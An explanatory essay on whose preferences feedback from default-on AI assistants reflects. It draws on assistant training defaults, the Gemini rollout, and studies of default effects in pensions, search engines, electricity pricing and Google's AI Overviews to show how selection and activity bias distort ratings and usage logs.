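# Whose preferences does feedback from default-on AI assistants measure?

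## What is collected from an assistant that is on by default, and from whom?

An AI assistant is on by default, or opt-out, when its maker switches it on for everyone and leaves each person to turn it off. An opt-in assistant stays off until someone turns it on. Phones, search engines, messaging apps and office programs now come with opt-out assistants. Their makers collect ratings, records of use and often whole conversations, and train new models on some of this data. They also treat it as evidence of what people want. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that the data helps it "better understand user needs and preferences". Those are the needs and preferences of the people whose data is collected, which leaves out many people.

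In August 2026, Google emailed users that it would start removing the older Google Assistant from Android phones on September 4 and replacing it with its newer AI assistant, Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (2026). The change applies even to an owner who has used Assistant for years, mostly for timers and calls, and never asked for Gemini. Once it reaches a phone, "Hey Google" and a long press of the power button both open Gemini, and the owner can't switch back. At the end of September, Simons (2026) reported in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* that the option to return had vanished from three phones of different makes. Google explains how to stop Gemini from opening by voice or touch.

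When the owner asks Gemini something, a separate setting, Keep Activity, affects what Google may do with the request. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers, as they stood in August 2026, Google uses chats to train its models while the setting is on, and saves them for 18 months unless the owner picks another period. Human reviewers read a subset, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, detached from the account, even if the owner deletes the originals. With Keep Activity off, Google holds chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the owner sends feedback. Google may then use the feedback together with the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them. Google also makes anonymised data from chats to improve its services, and no Gemini setting controls this.

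### Two defaults

The phone has two defaults that people often confuse. One controls whether the assistant is there, and the other controls whether conversations with it are used for training. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from a US digital-rights group, makes this distinction, noting that a person may find an AI feature useful or annoying and in either case may not want their work used for training.

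Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) catalogued in *Imposing AI* how companies push AI assistants on users. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. Strava, an exercise tracker, added AI comments to users' activities with no option to turn them off. Snapchat pinned its assistant above every other conversation. In Notion, a note-taking program, users could launch the AI by accident by pressing the space bar. WhatsApp's search bar, previously used to find contacts, now also led to Meta's assistant. The option to turn off training on personal data was less prominent, and on X using it took five steps. The examples came from the researchers' own software, their acquaintances and social media, so they show that these tactics exist but not how common they are.

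For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is solid for five. Amazon's written policies don't address the point, and King and colleagues coded it "Not Specified" in their comparison. They still count it among the six because Amazon tells users, in a notice in its Nova chatbot, that it may use their interactions to improve its AI models.

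The table gives more recent settings for personal accounts. The ChatGPT entry comes from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and the Copilot, Meta AI and Grok entries come from a comparison by Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide. Google wrote in March 2025 that Gemini's activity setting was on by default for users aged 18 or older, while younger users could turn it on. DeleteMe, a privacy company, also describes Gemini's Keep Activity setting as on by default.

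| Assistant | Training on personal chats | How a user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | On for adults | Turn off Keep Activity, and lose some connected apps |
| ChatGPT | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Claude | Switch preset to on | Turn it off at sign-up or in privacy settings |
| Copilot | On | Turn off "Training on conversation activity" |
| Meta AI | On | No simple switch in the US; formal objection in the EU and UK |
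| Grok | On | One switch for Grok chats, another for activity on X |

The two defaults need separate names because an assistant can be opt-in while its use of data for training is opt-out. People choose to use ChatGPT by opening its website or installing its app, but OpenAI can train on their data unless they opt out.

Some products ask for permission before using data for training. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and API customers by default, and it invites some of them to opt in to sharing feedback and other data. Google asks before it trains on voice recordings or on video from Gemini Live, the spoken mode, although the Keep Activity setting covers the transcripts. For business customers, the organisation makes the choice, and its employees' own wishes go unrecorded whether or not it opts in.

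### What Anthropic changed in 2025

Anthropic also used to ask users of its assistant, Claude, before training on their chats. Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, it trained on chats only if the user opted in, reported the material, or had a conversation flagged for safety review. Sources disagree about what replaced that rule. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* said that Anthropic would not turn collection on automatically, and Caswell calls the new arrangement an opt-in. Wheeler's (2025) *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes a change from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues describe the same change as Wheeler in their main text, but the reverse in a footnote.

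Anthropic's own documents mostly describe an opt-out setting. Its policy, in a copy kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas, lets the company train on chats "unless you opt out through your account settings". BGR was right to the extent that existing users had to make a choice. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave them until October 8, 2025 to accept the new terms, after which they had to make a selection on the training setting to keep using Claude. But the pop-up they saw was consistent with the opt-out policy. The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025) describes a big black "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to "On". Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that new users met the same preset at sign-up.

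This is an opt-out, but every existing user who stayed had to get past a screen presenting the choice, which most defaults don't require. Still, when someone clicked "Accept" without touching the switch, the click doesn't show whether they wanted to help train Claude or just wanted to close the window.

### From feedback to a trained model

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a signal that a company infers from behaviour, such as the user coming back the next day, rephrasing the request, or clicking away. Preference data record which of two or more answers someone preferred. A side-by-side choice provides this directly. A company can also infer a preference from behaviour, for instance by treating an answer that a user kept as better than one they asked to have redone, but it then has to guess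 why the user kept one and not the other.

A reward model is a model that engineers train on these records to predict how highly people would rate an answer. For a request x, it gives the preferred answer a and the rejected answer b the scores r(x,a) and r(x,b). A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between the scores into the probability that a person would choose a over b: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,a) − r(x,b))). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of −log P over all the records, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. (With a single thumbs rating, the score can instead predict the chance of a thumbs-up.) Engineers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started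 with. In the plain version of this sum, every record has the same weight, so someone who makes 200 comparisons counts 200 times, and the formula does not adjust for people who make none.

### Where people drop out

Some people never encounter the default-on assistant. Android Authority noted that Google is, for now, leaving the old Assistant on phones that fall short of Gemini's minimum requirements and in regions where Gemini isn't available. The hardware rule presumably affects owners of older and cheaper phones most. Google can count the people who still use Assistant, but it has no comparable record of people who own no device that runs either product.

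Others, the refusers, encounter the assistant and switch it off. The phone owner joins them by removing Gemini from the power button and the voice command. Google lists device settings and interaction logs among the data it collects, so it can probably count many refusers, but a changed setting doesn't show why someone changed it. Some owners give their reasons elsewhere. *Google Pixel owners say 'Geminification' has 'ruined' their phones* (Wood, 2026) reports on complaints that owners of Google's own phones posted on Reddit. These complaints are anecdotal and don't show how many owners agree, but they illustrate how discontent can bypass the product's feedback form. King and colleagues mention press reports that Google licensed Reddit data for training, so such a complaint might reach a Gemini model as text, with no rated answer attached.

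Some people leave the assistant on but don't use it. Google can identify this group fairly well because it keeps information about how often a person uses Gemini until they delete their Google account. But a record of no use doesn't show whether the person dislikes Gemini, doesn't need it or doesn't know it is there. The count of users may also include people who activated Gemini by accident. Google acknowledges that a noise resembling "Hey Google" or a stray touch may activate Gemini, and that if Gemini responds, it treats the input as a normal activation.

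People who use the assistant but refuse training are the easiest missing group to count, since the refusal is a setting. They probably care more about privacy than those who stay in, but the choice also depends on what they lose by refusing. Turning off Keep Activity cuts Gemini off from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, so a person who relies on Gemini to search their email has a reason to leave it on. A US user who objects to Meta's training has no simple switch and may have to stop talking to Meta AI altogether, in which case the objection shows up as non-use. Refusal also applies only to later training runs. In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic warns that data already in a trained model, or in a training run under way, stays there. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reserve the right to use a conversation that a user has rated or reported, even if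 that user has refused training, so the training data from these people comes mainly from conversations where an answer prompted them to rate or report it.

The training data also excludes some individual conversations and whole classes of account. Anthropic does not use deleted chats for future training, and both it and OpenAI leave out chats that users mark as incognito or temporary. People presumably choose those modes for the subjects they least want on record, such as illness or debt, so more is lost on some topics than on others. Companies can still log that someone used such a mode. Business accounts are a larger exclusion, though the companies know how many they have. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying organisations get by default the privacy that consumers have to seek out. As a result, much work done under company contracts is absent from the training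 data, while work done on personal plans, including coding sessions with Claude, remains eligible.

When a user doesn't rate an answer, the company may still have the request, the reply and whatever the user did next, but not the user's judgement. If ratings were missing at random, the results would only be less precise. But if people mostly rate when they are delighted or furious, then whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Statisticians call this missing not at random, and collecting more ratings in the same way does not help. Even the company can find it hard to tell who the raters are. Anthropic explains in *Is my data used for model training?* that it detaches a rating from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations, which protects privacy but makes the sample harder to check.

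These losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 phone owners are glad to have the assistant and 400 would rather not have it. In the first group, 80% use it and 90% of those users leave training on. In the second, the figures are 25% and 70%. The data then includes 432 people from the first group and 70 from the second, so the second group's share falls from 40% of owners to 14% of the people in the data. If one in fifty people in each group then rates an answer, only about ten raters remain, but the second group's expected share is still 14%. The small number of raters makes the estimate noisy, but the distortion comes from the earlier difference in how many people each group lost. Selection bias is the error that results when the people who stay also differ from the target population (the people whose preferences one wants to know) in the thing being measured.

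### Satisfied with what?

How much the distortion matters depends on the question. If the question is whether an answer satisfied the person who asked for it, the target population is the people who make requests, so the absence of people who never use the assistant doesn't bias the result. Ratings are direct evidence on this question, but they leave out users who don't rate the answers they get.

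Any measure of whether people want the assistant at all has to account for everyone who was given it, including those who switched it off or never used it. A phone owner may give Gemini a thumbs-up for setting a timer correctly and still want the old Google Assistant back, but the rating records only their opinion of how it handled the timer.

The target population is wider still for views on how AI should behave, such as when it should refuse a request or whether it should take sides in politics, because an assistant's conduct affects people who don't use it. A user may give a high rating to a persuasive but misleading letter that an assistant wrote, while the person who receives it may well think the assistant should have declined to write it, even if they have never used the app.

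## What does leaving a default switched on reveal about a person?

Most people who can switch an AI feature off leave it on. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has given figures on this for AI features that users had objected to. On December 16, 2025, its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, described a plan to turn Firefox into "a modern AI browser". Users reacted angrily, as TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* reported, and he promised that they would be able to turn the AI off from early 2026. Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged* quotes a user who replied that Mozilla should stop calling the features opt-in, because anything with a kill switch is "clearly opt-out".

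Firefox 148 added a settings panel, described in Mozilla's *Old habits die hard*, where one control, "Block AI Enhancements", turns off every AI feature and separate controls turn off each one. The choice persists when the browser updates. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned off every AI feature and 3% turned off specific ones. People were more likely to turn off features that felt close to generative AI than tools such as translation.

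These are small percentages of a large number. The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* reports that Firefox has around 200 million monthly users. If the percentages apply to all of them, about two million people blocked AI entirely and another six million blocked part of it, which is enough people for a loud backlash. The count excludes anyone who was angry enough to switch to another browser.

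The Next Web took the figures to mean that people wanted the option but "did not want to use it". Enzor-DeMeo was more cautious: "It would be another mistake to read that as people loving AI." He cited a 2026 Pew survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. His caution is right, but the survey supports it only weakly, because a person can distrust AI companies and still like a translation button.

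### What each explanation predicts

A switch can go almost unused for at least four reasons. People may be content with the features, dislike them too mildly to go through the settings, never have considered the question, or not know that the switch exists. Each explanation predicts a different result if Mozilla made everyone choose, or shipped Firefox with the AI features off.

| Explanation | If everyone had to choose | If the features started off |
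|---|---|---|
| Contentment | Nearly everyone keeps them | Nearly everyone turns them on |
| Effort | People with mild objections drop them | Only people who want them strongly turn them on |
| Inattention | People pick what they prefer, whatever that is | Most leave them off |
| Not knowing about the switch | The same, and a notice alone would also prompt some to switch | Most leave them off unless someone tells them |

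The explanations also lead to different predictions about who switches. If effort holds people back, those with the most to gain should be the most likely to switch, but if people aren't paying attention, switching should have little to do with what they stand to gain.

Firefox's figures aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because Mozilla has reported behaviour under only one default. Many users may also have little at stake. Enzor-DeMeo describes the features as optional, and someone who never opens one has little reason to look for a way to block it. Better evidence comes from pensions, search engines and electricity, where researchers could observe what people did when the default changed.

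### The same pension under two defaults

In April 1998 a large US health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement account that workers pay into from their wages. Until then, employees had to sign up by filling in a form or making a phone call. Under the new system, the company put 3% of new employees' pay into a money market fund, and they could leave or change the settings at any time.

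*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before a company began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan with those hired in the year after. When each group had been in the job for 3 to 15 months, 37% of those who had to sign up were saving through the plan, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically.

Participation was 86% when employees were enrolled by default and 49 percentage points lower when they had to sign up, so contentment alone doesn't explain why 86% stayed in. The participation of those additional employees depended on the default. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period when it changed the default, which could have confused the comparison. But Madrian and Shea found that earlier eligibility made almost no difference by itself, since 49% of employees were saving after 15 to 27 months whether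 or not they had had to wait a year.

The number of people who opt in depends on when someone counts them, so the 37% is not a fixed group of people who want a pension. A year later, 49% of the employees hired before the change were saving. Some of them had presumably meant to join all along and taken their time, though by then the company was also matching part of their contributions.

Defaults also affected people who would have joined anyway. Three-quarters of the savers hired under automatic enrolment paid in exactly 3%, a rate that only about 10% of other savers had picked. Madrian and Shea calculated that 53% of the new employees would have been at 3% if the default had changed only who joined, but 65% were. The extra 12% would probably have signed up without help and chosen a different rate, but they kept the company's.

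Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice from the company. Advice is a fifth explanation, and it could also apply to software. A person may leave an assistant on because they assume its maker knows which setting is best. This also means that keeping a preset option is poor evidence of what a user prefers, even if the user is enthusiastic.

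### Choosing, trying and forgetting

Search engines are closer to AI assistants, and a 2024 experiment tested several of the explanations separately. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited US desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded which search engine they used over the next two months. The researchers randomly assigned participants to treatments, three of which matter here.

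The researchers asked people in the active-choice group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. This removed most of the effort and made everyone consider the question. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing, while 14% of the few Bing users chose Google. More than half of the Google users had said they used Google partly because it was the browser's default, so people can pick up a habit from a default and still endorse it when asked.

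Most of these people knew little about Bing, which weakens this evidence that contentment explains nearly all of Google's share. The researchers offered people in the paid-switch group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again with no money at stake. Of the Google users who had switched for $10, 33% stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed and answered an exit survey said Bing was better than they had expected, and most said they had got used to it. Comparing whole groups is fairer, because some people had refused the money. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the paid-switch group and 2.5% in the active-choice group.

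People's preference for Google was often weak. An offer of $1 gave Bing 31% of searches during the two weeks. But an offer of $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%, so some people must have cared a lot about staying with Google.

The changed-default group shows what happens when people have to act to get their old search engine back. The researchers offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and 81% of Google users accepted. After that, the researchers gave them no further instructions or payments. Among those who switched, Bing's share of searches fell to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 42% of those still on Bing said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

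Two people in this group could therefore have the same settings, one because they had come to like Bing and the other because they had forgotten about it. A log of searches would record both as regular Bing users.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results of all the groups. They estimated that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice and that the cost of switching is negligible for those who do. People who don't pay attention can still have a preference. In the model, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave the average consumer $73 a year worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing.

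The participants were paid survey-takers who used desktop computers and were better educated and better off than the average American. People who use only a phone may find it harder to switch and may pay less attention to the choice. Still, the group whose default was changed resembles phone owners whose Google Assistant is replaced by Gemini, except that the phone owners cannot go back. Google's data would therefore never show the gradual return to the old product, which in the experiment revealed how many people had not wanted the new one.

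### Willing, passive and refusing households

An experiment on electricity prices comes closest to answering this question. It assigned defaults at random and then measured people's behavior under them every hour. The results can be used to sort people into three groups. Willing users would switch something on if it were off by default, passive users keep whichever setting is the default, and refusers would switch it off if it were on. This sorting assumes that nobody does the opposite of whatever the default is. In the pension study, about 37% of new employees were willing users, 49% were passive users and 14% were refusers.

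Between 2011 and 2013 the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public electricity company in California, tested two new pricing plans. Under one plan, power cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on summer weekdays. Under the other, it cost 75 cents in those hours, but only on 12 days each summer, which the company announced at least a day ahead. At other times, customers on both plans paid slightly less than the standard rate, which was about 9 cents, or 18 cents for heavier use.

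*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment in which a company invited some households to join a pricing plan and told others that they would be on it unless they opted out. A control group heard nothing and kept the standard rate.

About 20% of the invited households opted in. Fewer than 5% of the households enrolled by default opted out before their plan began. That leaves roughly three-quarters who were passive and would neither opt in when invited nor opt out when enrolled. After two summers, about 90% of the default households that hadn't moved were still on their plan.

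The number of households that opted in depended on how hard the company tried to recruit them. Invited households received two mailed packets and a notice on the front door, then two months of phone calls. About half of those that joined did so during the phone campaign. Fowlie and colleagues note that such programmes typically recruit only 2–10% of households. A software company that offers an opt-in setting without advertising it should also expect a small group, and probably one more enthusiastic than a group recruited this heavily.

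#### What the passive households did

The average effect on passive households can be calculated from the random assignment, even though individual passive households can't be told apart from willing ones under the default. For the plan with 12 expensive days, households invited to opt in cut their use during the expensive hours by an average of 0.129 kilowatt-hours per hour, counting everyone who received the invitation. Households on the plan by default cut theirs by 0.305. Willing households are on the plan in both groups and refusers are on it in neither, so the difference of 0.176 must come from passive households. They made up about 73% of the sample over the two summers, so they each cut their use by about 0.24 on average (0.176 divided by 0.73).

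Willing households cut their use by 0.658, about 2.7 times as much as passive ones. This calculation assumes that willing households respond equally whether they signed up or the company enrolled them. If signing up makes people try harder, the method overstates the response of willing households and understates that of passive ones.

Passive households therefore did respond to the plan. They cut their use when prices rose, and by more in the second summer than in the first, while willing households on the same plan responded less over time. Households whose bills had jumped by at least 20% in the first summer cut back especially strongly in the second, perhaps because they had noticed the increase. Passive users of an assistant may likewise become more active over time, so their early behaviour is an unreliable guide to their later behaviour.

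Making the plan the default brought in several times as many households. The willing households were about a fifth of all households, yet they still accounted for 42% of the total reduction the company measured (0.129 of 0.305).

#### Why they stayed

Fowlie and colleagues then asked why so many households kept the default. They used earlier meter readings to calculate how each household's bill would change on the new plan if its habits stayed the same. This predicted change had almost no connection to whether households joined or left the plan. If effort were the explanation, those with the most to gain from joining or leaving should have done so. Of the households that opted out of the plan with 12 expensive days, 48% would have saved money on it. A model in which effort alone held people back implied that they found a phone call, a text or an email implausibly burdensome.

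Procrastination explained the results little better. Invited households had a deadline of June 1, 2012, while default households could leave whenever they liked. A deadline should prompt people who mean to act but put it off, so the connection between savings and choice should have been clearly stronger among invited households. It was only slightly stronger for the plan with daily peaks, and the researchers detected no difference for the plan with 12 expensive days.

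Inattention is a better explanation, and it may have been sensible. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that working out which plan was better would have gained the average household between $3 and $31 over two years, depending on the assumptions. Many people would reasonably choose not to study their electricity use for that amount. But the researchers could not rule out that customers saw the default as a recommendation from a company they trusted.

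If people ignore a choice because little depends on it, leaving the default alone reveals at least that they expect the choice not to matter much. Fowlie and colleagues find this plausible for electricity plans, but Allcott and colleagues treat inattention to search engines as a mistake and argue from their data that people were not sensibly saving effort. I expect AI assistants to include both kinds of case. An unused button barely affects a person, but a training setting may cover years of private conversations, and someone who has never opened the settings page hasn't weighed the consequences.

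Opting out is also an ambiguous sign of what people prefer. Nearly half of the households that refused the plan with 12 expensive days would have saved money on it. They may have disliked the idea of variable prices or guessed wrong about their bills.

#### A satisfaction survey with a problem

After the second summer, the electricity company surveyed the households on the new plans. Almost 90% of those who answered were very or somewhat satisfied, with no significant difference between households that had opted in and those on the plan by default. When the survey asked whether they wanted to keep their plan, under 7% of each group said no.

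Only a fifth of households signed up for the plan when they had to ask for it, even after months of letters and calls. So when households kept the plan as a default, that didn't prove they had wanted it all along, though a company could easily present it that way. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that many people came to prefer the plan after using it, as some Google users did with Bing. If so, the preference is real, but the default helped create it.

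The survey respondents were also not a random sample. Of the participants who had opted in, 36% replied, compared with 26% of those on the plan by default. The default group included some willing households, and if they replied at the same 36%, the rate for passive households was about 23%. Opt-in customers were more likely to agree strongly that they wanted to stay, while default customers more often had no opinion.

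### How far the results carry over

Default effects vary greatly. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. But ten of the 58 comparisons showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Effects were larger for consumer choices, and where people took the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Time to think may also matter. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) found that the default had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide, which supports the view that defaults work best on people who give the choice little thought.

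Researchers disagree about whether averages like this are inflated because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Researchers disagree most about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, including defaults. A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues had found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, reanalysed its data and found signs of substantial publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, concluded that no evidence of an effect remained after correcting for this bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of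 nudge interventions*, also found a corrected average close to zero, as Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) recounts.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the original and corrected averages are both meaningless because they combine results that cannot sensibly be compared. Replication Index also objects that one average doesn't give the effect of any specific intervention. This seems right. An average near zero across all nudges does not refute the 49-point difference at one company, and the 27-point average for defaults does not predict the effect for an AI assistant. An assistant's maker would have to vary the default and see who keeps the setting they are given to learn how many users are passive.

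### Is default-on data more representative?

A default brings in people who would never have signed up, which can make the participants much more like the population. In the pension study, 43% of white employees and 22% of black employees were saving when employees had to sign up, compared with 88% and 81% under automatic enrolment. The participation gap between the highest and lowest pay groups shrank from about 55 percentage points to 15. An AI company could reasonably cite results like these to argue that its default-on data covers people an opt-in programme would miss.

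But coverage is only part of the problem, because people who are equally covered may not be equally active. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company wants to know how many people in a population of 1,000 would like its assistant to volunteer suggestions. The population contains 200 willing users, 700 passive users and 100 refusers, and 80% of the willing users, 50% of the passive users and 20% of the refusers would like suggestions. That makes 160 + 350 + 20 = 530 people, so the true figure is 53%.

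If the assistant is opt-in, the data include only the willing users, and the company gets 80%. If it is on by default, the data also include the passive users, and counting each person once gives 510 out of 900, or 57%. This is much closer to the true figure, and the remaining error of four points comes from the missing refusers.

However, companies often count messages or ratings instead of people. If each willing user sends ten messages for every one from a passive user, there are 2,000 messages from willing users for every 700 from passive users, and the result weighted by message is 72%. If willing users also rate their messages four times as often, they produce 8,000 ratings for every 700 from passive users, and the result weighted by rating is 78%. The default has multiplied the number of people in the data by four and a half, but the result is almost the same as with an opt-in assistant.

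| What the company counts | Willing users' share of the data | Share who want suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including refusers | 20% | 53% |
| People, opt-in | 100% | 80% |
| People, default-on | 22% | 57% |
| Messages, default-on | 74% | 72% |
| Ratings, default-on | 92% | 78% |

If a willing user produces k records for each record from a passive user, the default-on result is (160k + 350) / (200k + 700). This rises from 57% when k is 1 towards 80% as k grows. In the electricity experiment, willing households responded 2.7 times as strongly as passive ones during the most expensive hours. Using an assistant is a different kind of behaviour, but if k were 2.7 here, the result would be 63%. The difference in activity therefore doesn't have to be extreme to undo a good part of what was gained by having the assistant on by default.

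The example also depends on willing and passive users wanting different things. If half of each group wanted suggestions, the result would be the same however active each group was. And it assumes that opinions stay fixed, but some people in the search and electricity experiments seem to have changed their minds after trying the default.

Refusers have little effect on the average when they are few. If 1% of users block AI in Firefox, leaving them out can't shift an average over all users by more than about one percentage point, however strongly they disagree with everyone else. They matter much more if the question is whether anyone has a serious objection. The large group of people who leave the assistant on but hardly use it is a greater threat to the accuracy of the average.

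One advantage of opt-in data is that it clearly describes people who want the assistant, and the 80% in the example is accurate for them. The 78% from default-on ratings combines those people with others who would not have signed up, and the company cannot separate the two groups if it has only used one default. It could truthfully say that its assistant reaches 90% of the population, even though 92% of its ratings come from the 20% who would have signed up anyway.

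Counting each person once solves this problem if everyone leaves some usable record, but ratings are rare, and many people never give one. Suppose that in a month a willing user sends 100 messages and rates one in 100 on average, while a passive user sends 10 and rates one in 400, which keeps the ratios of ten and four from the example. About 63% of willing users would then rate something that month, but only about 2.5% of passive users would, leaving roughly 127 willing and 17 passive raters. Even if the company counted each rater once, it would conclude that 76% of people want suggestions.

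## What do usage logs measure when users did not choose the feature?

Few people rate an AI's answers, but a company can log what nearly everyone does with its product. When a feature appears without users asking for it, the log reflects both the company's decisions and the users' decisions.

When someone types a question into Google, its software determines whether an AI Overview, a summary by Google's Gemini models, appears above the usual links. A log can record that the summary appeared, where it was on the page and how long it stayed on screen. It can also record which links the person clicked, how long they stayed away and what they searched for next. The person chose what to search for and which links to click, but not whether a summary would appear.

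Exposure, use and endorsement are different things. A person is exposed to a feature when it appears in front of them. They use it when they rely on it, for instance by reading a summary to answer their question. They endorse it if they would choose to have it when they could go without it. Logs record exposure well. They record use less well, because someone who reads a summary and someone who ignores it can leave the same trace. They usually contain no evidence of endorsement, because users had no choice about having the feature.

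*Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summaries have over 2 billion monthly users. Since users don't have to ask for a summary, this figure presumably counts everyone who had one on their screen, including people who always scroll past it.

What people do after seeing an AI overview is also hard to interpret. Search researchers have long treated a visit of more than 30 seconds to a web page as a sign that the page was useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that the same visit could count for or against an AI overview. The person may have gone to the page because the overview didn't answer their question, or because it made them curious about something related.

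Wang and colleagues collected 554 satisfaction ratings from 31 participants using an experimental search engine, and 6,589 from users of a commercial one that showed a pop-up questionnaire under the summary. They then trained a language model to interpret each action in context and predict the rating, which it did better than older methods. So logs do contain information about satisfaction, but the researchers could only extract it after asking some users how satisfied they were.

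### An experiment that hid the summaries

A log also can't show what people would have done without the feature. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing data from 900 US adults, who clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The paper doesn't claim that AI Overviews caused the difference. Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview, and someone looking up the height of a mountain might not have clicked anything with or without one.

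Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved this problem by changing what people saw. In January 2026 they recruited US adults who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 took part. The researchers dropped people who browsed very little and 19 who worked for Google as search-quality raters.

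The extension randomly assigned each participant to a group. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

Agarwal and Sen originally reported that the summaries cut clicks to outside websites by 38%. The figures below come from their June 2026 revision, as reported by PPC Land, a search marketing trade publication. The revision covers 68,089 searches by the first two groups, about 41% of which triggered a summary. The click figures are for those searches only and exclude clicks on ads.

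| Result | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches ending without such a click | 73% | 54% |
| Overall satisfaction with Google, out of 5 | about 4.0 | about 4.0 |

The summaries reduced clicks by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger a summary, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. In Seufert's interview with them, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the researchers said they swapped the groups after the first two weeks and got consistent results.

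A company could easily overstate a feature's use from its logs. Of every 100 searches with a summary, 73 ended without a click. Google might count all 73 as questions the summary answered, even though about 54 would have ended without a click anyway. The summary made the difference in about 19, and the log doesn't show whether those people found a good answer or stopped looking.

Hardly anyone noticed that the summaries were gone. In the final survey, over 95% of people in both groups said they had seen no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen read the comments from those who weren't sure and found that none had worked out what was different. Radsch (2026), who discussed the paper with its authors at a seminar, reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that only one participant thought the study was about AI Overviews.

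In the interview with Seufert, Agarwal suggested that people pay attention to whatever is at the top of the page. If a summary is there, they read it and don't need to click, but they are just as happy with the links when there is no summary. On this account, Google's logs would accurately record that people use the summaries, but people use them because Google put them at the top. Similarly, the passive households in the electricity experiment responded to a pricing plan that most of them would never have signed up for.

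### How small an improvement could the study have missed?

The June version of the paper calls the satisfaction results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning the difference was close to zero and the margin of error was small. That margin depends on how many people answered and how much their answers varied. In the April draft, 713 people in the two main groups stayed active for the full two weeks, and about 90% of them answered the survey, which gives roughly 320 answers per group.

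A study with n people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × s × √(2/n), where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. With 320 people per group, this is 0.22 × s. The draft doesn't give s, but for ratings on a five-point scale it is often between 0.8 and 1. The study could therefore have missed an improvement of up to about 0.2 points, the equivalent of the summaries leading one person in five to give a rating one point higher.

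The summaries appeared in only 41% of searches. If people's overall satisfaction is an average over all their searches, an overall improvement of 0.2 points corresponds to about 0.5 points on each search with a summary, which isn't trivial. The survey also asked people to look back over two weeks, and Agarwal told Seufert that it might miss small gains in convenience that people had forgotten by then.

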